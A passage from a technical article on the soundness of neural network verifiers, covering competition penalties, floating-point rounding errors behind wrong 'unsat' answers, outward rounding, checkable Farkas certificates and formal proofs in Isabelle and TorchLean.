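| Agate | 254 | 955 | Sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Sentence classification (86) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | Encoded 3-SAT formulas (14) |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shift (7) |
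| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | Encoded 3-SAT formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Ladner and colleagues combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples in these counts, so the counts don't show how many proofs were false. Part of Agate's total comes from a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

A low penalty count does not establish soundness either, because the competition penalises a false "unsat" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, received credit for 204 "unsat" answers and only two penalties. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108 correct answers and no penalties. This is a good result for AI-written code, but it does not establish that Vibecheck is sound.

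Rounding also affects how the competition scores tools. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly. If its output missed the output conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. The check runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, so results very close to a boundary still depend on the software.

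In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested verifiers on nine queries from the competition's 3-SAT benchmark. They switched off the attacks that normally find counterexamples first, so the tools had to rely on their proof methods. α,β-CROWN gave wrong "unsat" answers for two queries on a CPU and for one on a GPU. PyRAT gave two wrong "unsat" answers on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, but the test does not rule out other bugs. With its competition settings, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 queries in this benchmark correctly.

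### Rounding outwards

The standard defence is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, this bounds the first sum in 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the result lies in [0, 2]. This range contains both the exact value, 1, and 0, which a single-precision program gets by computing from left to right.

But if the verifier cancels the large numbers first, its range is [1, 1], which excludes the program's 0. A range rounded outward always contains the exact value, but Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, it is certain to contain the program's value only if the verifier adds in a suitable order, such as the fixed order the program uses. They suspect that finding a suitable order is NP-hard when the program's order can vary.

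Outward rounding can also be slow. PyRAT offers it only on CPUs because its GPU library cannot control the rounding direction. With outward rounding on, PyRAT settled one of the nine 3-SAT queries within five minutes.

Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outwards on both kinds of processor. It keeps a range for every neuron, narrows these ranges using the network's equations and the output condition, and splits the input box when it can't narrow them further. JET gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two of the nine queries, both with counterexamples. Since it never answered "unsat", the experiment provides little evidence about whether its proofs are reliable.

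### Safety margins on thresholds

A user can also prove a slightly stronger property. If every logit the program computes is within r of its exact value, each logit gap is within 2r of its exact value. To certify the program for the asymmetric property, the verifier must lower the required gap at x from γ to γ − 2r. At x′, it must count another class as winning even if that class's exact logit is up to 2r below the original class's.

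A small r raises the minimum κ only slightly. In the earlier differential zonotope example, where the gap changes by at most 0.3, the asymmetric property holds for κ ≥ 0.5744. With r = 0.001, this minimum rises to 0.5754.

The proof of the error r must cover every permitted input. For a sum of m numbers in single precision, standard numerical analysis limits the error to (m − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 100 numbers between −1 and 1, this limit is at most about 0.0006. For 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, it is about 4, which is larger than the exact sum of 1, so the computed result is unreliable. A full analysis must also include the rounding of products and carry all errors through the later layers. The analysis is valid only if the program uses at least the assumed precision and no number overflows.

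The threshold γ also needs rounding, because it is usually irrational. In a premise, the verifier must round γ down to avoid excluding any confident input. In a conclusion such as "confidence stays above κ", it must round the sufficient gap γ + ln(n − 1) up.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A solver does not have to be trustworthy if it supplies a proof that a simpler program can check. For linear conditions, the proof can be a list of multipliers. Take the same zonotope example with κ = 0.6, so γ = ln 1.5, which rounds down to 0.405. A violation would need a gap g at x and a gap g′ at x′ with

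- g ≥ 0.405
- −g′ ≥ 0
- g′ − g ≥ −0.3

Adding the three conditions, each multiplied by 1, gives 0 ≥ 0.105, which is false, so no violation exists. By Farkas' lemma, multipliers that produce such a contradiction exist whenever a linear program has no solution. A checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do exactly with fractions.

The multipliers can be slightly wrong. The variables in a zonotope lie between −1 and 1, so any terms that don't cancel contribute at most the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients. The proof still holds if this sum is less than the size of the contradiction.

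A complete certificate must also justify the zonotopes and show that the splits cover every allowed pair, so it can be very large. For TwoSafe's longest ACAS Xu proof, which has 168,798 splits, a certificate could need more than three million contradictions.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to particular tools and cannot check other tools' verdicts. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "unsat" answers.

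### What Isabelle has checked

A proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof with a small trusted program. Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle for two lemmas of the halo-zonotope method and proved the other results on paper:

| Result | Proof |
|---|---|
| Lemma 3.2: the asymmetric property implies the symmetric one | On paper |
| Lemma 4.5: the starting zonotopes contain exactly the allowed pairs | Isabelle |
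| The zonotopes remain sound from layer to layer | On paper, by Teuber and colleagues |
| Lemma 4.8: if no linear program has a solution, the property holds | On paper |
| Lemma 4.10: splitting loses no pairs | Isabelle |
| Theorem 4.11: every "safe" verdict is correct | On paper |

The two Isabelle lemmas cover the steps where a method for pairs can most easily miss some pairs. Proof assistants are also good at exposing hidden assumptions. The 2024 proof relied on an unjustified assumption that f and f̂ agree on the class of x′, which Isabelle would have rejected.

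Both lemmas are about real numbers, but TwoSafe is written in Julia and calls Gurobi, and both programs use floating-point arithmetic. Even the coefficients 0.45 and 0.05 from the earlier example have no exact binary form. The Isabelle proofs therefore do not guarantee that the program is correct.

### TorchLean and its checker

In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to bring the network, its arithmetic and the proof closer together. A user defines a network in Lean, and the framework translates it into a graph of basic operations with a precise mathematical meaning. Training, execution and verification all refer to this graph. TorchLean accepts bounds from an external verifier only after its own checker confirms them. The checker examines the shapes of the data, the order of operations, the bounds at each step and the final requirement.

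Their logit-margin certificate shows that the correct class keeps the largest logit for every permitted perturbation of an image. They tested it on a linear classifier for 8 × 8-pixel images of handwritten digits. The classifier was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318 for a tolerance of 0.02, averaging 0.032 milliseconds per image.

This case is easy to verify because a linear classifier has no ReLUs, so a short formula gives the exact worst-case margin. The certificate also covers only one image at a time and does not address confidence. To prove that confidence stays above κ, the checker would have to require a margin above γ + ln(n − 1) instead of 0.

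On 30 competition-style queries about a larger digit network, the bounds computed in Lean proved at most six, while an external version of α-CROWN proved 13. The external results count as TorchLean proofs only after the checker replays them.

TorchLean can reason about rounding because it includes a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic. George and colleagues prove that the model's basic operations round correctly as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs. But the model is slow. In one experiment on training a controller, a stage that took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software took about 1,212 seconds with the model.

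TorchLean can instead use ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, as it did for the competition-style queries. Lean's proof checker cannot reason about this arithmetic, so users have to trust it, along with the code for graphics processors and the Python script that converts competition files into TorchLean's format. If the script converts a layer incorrectly, the checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong network.
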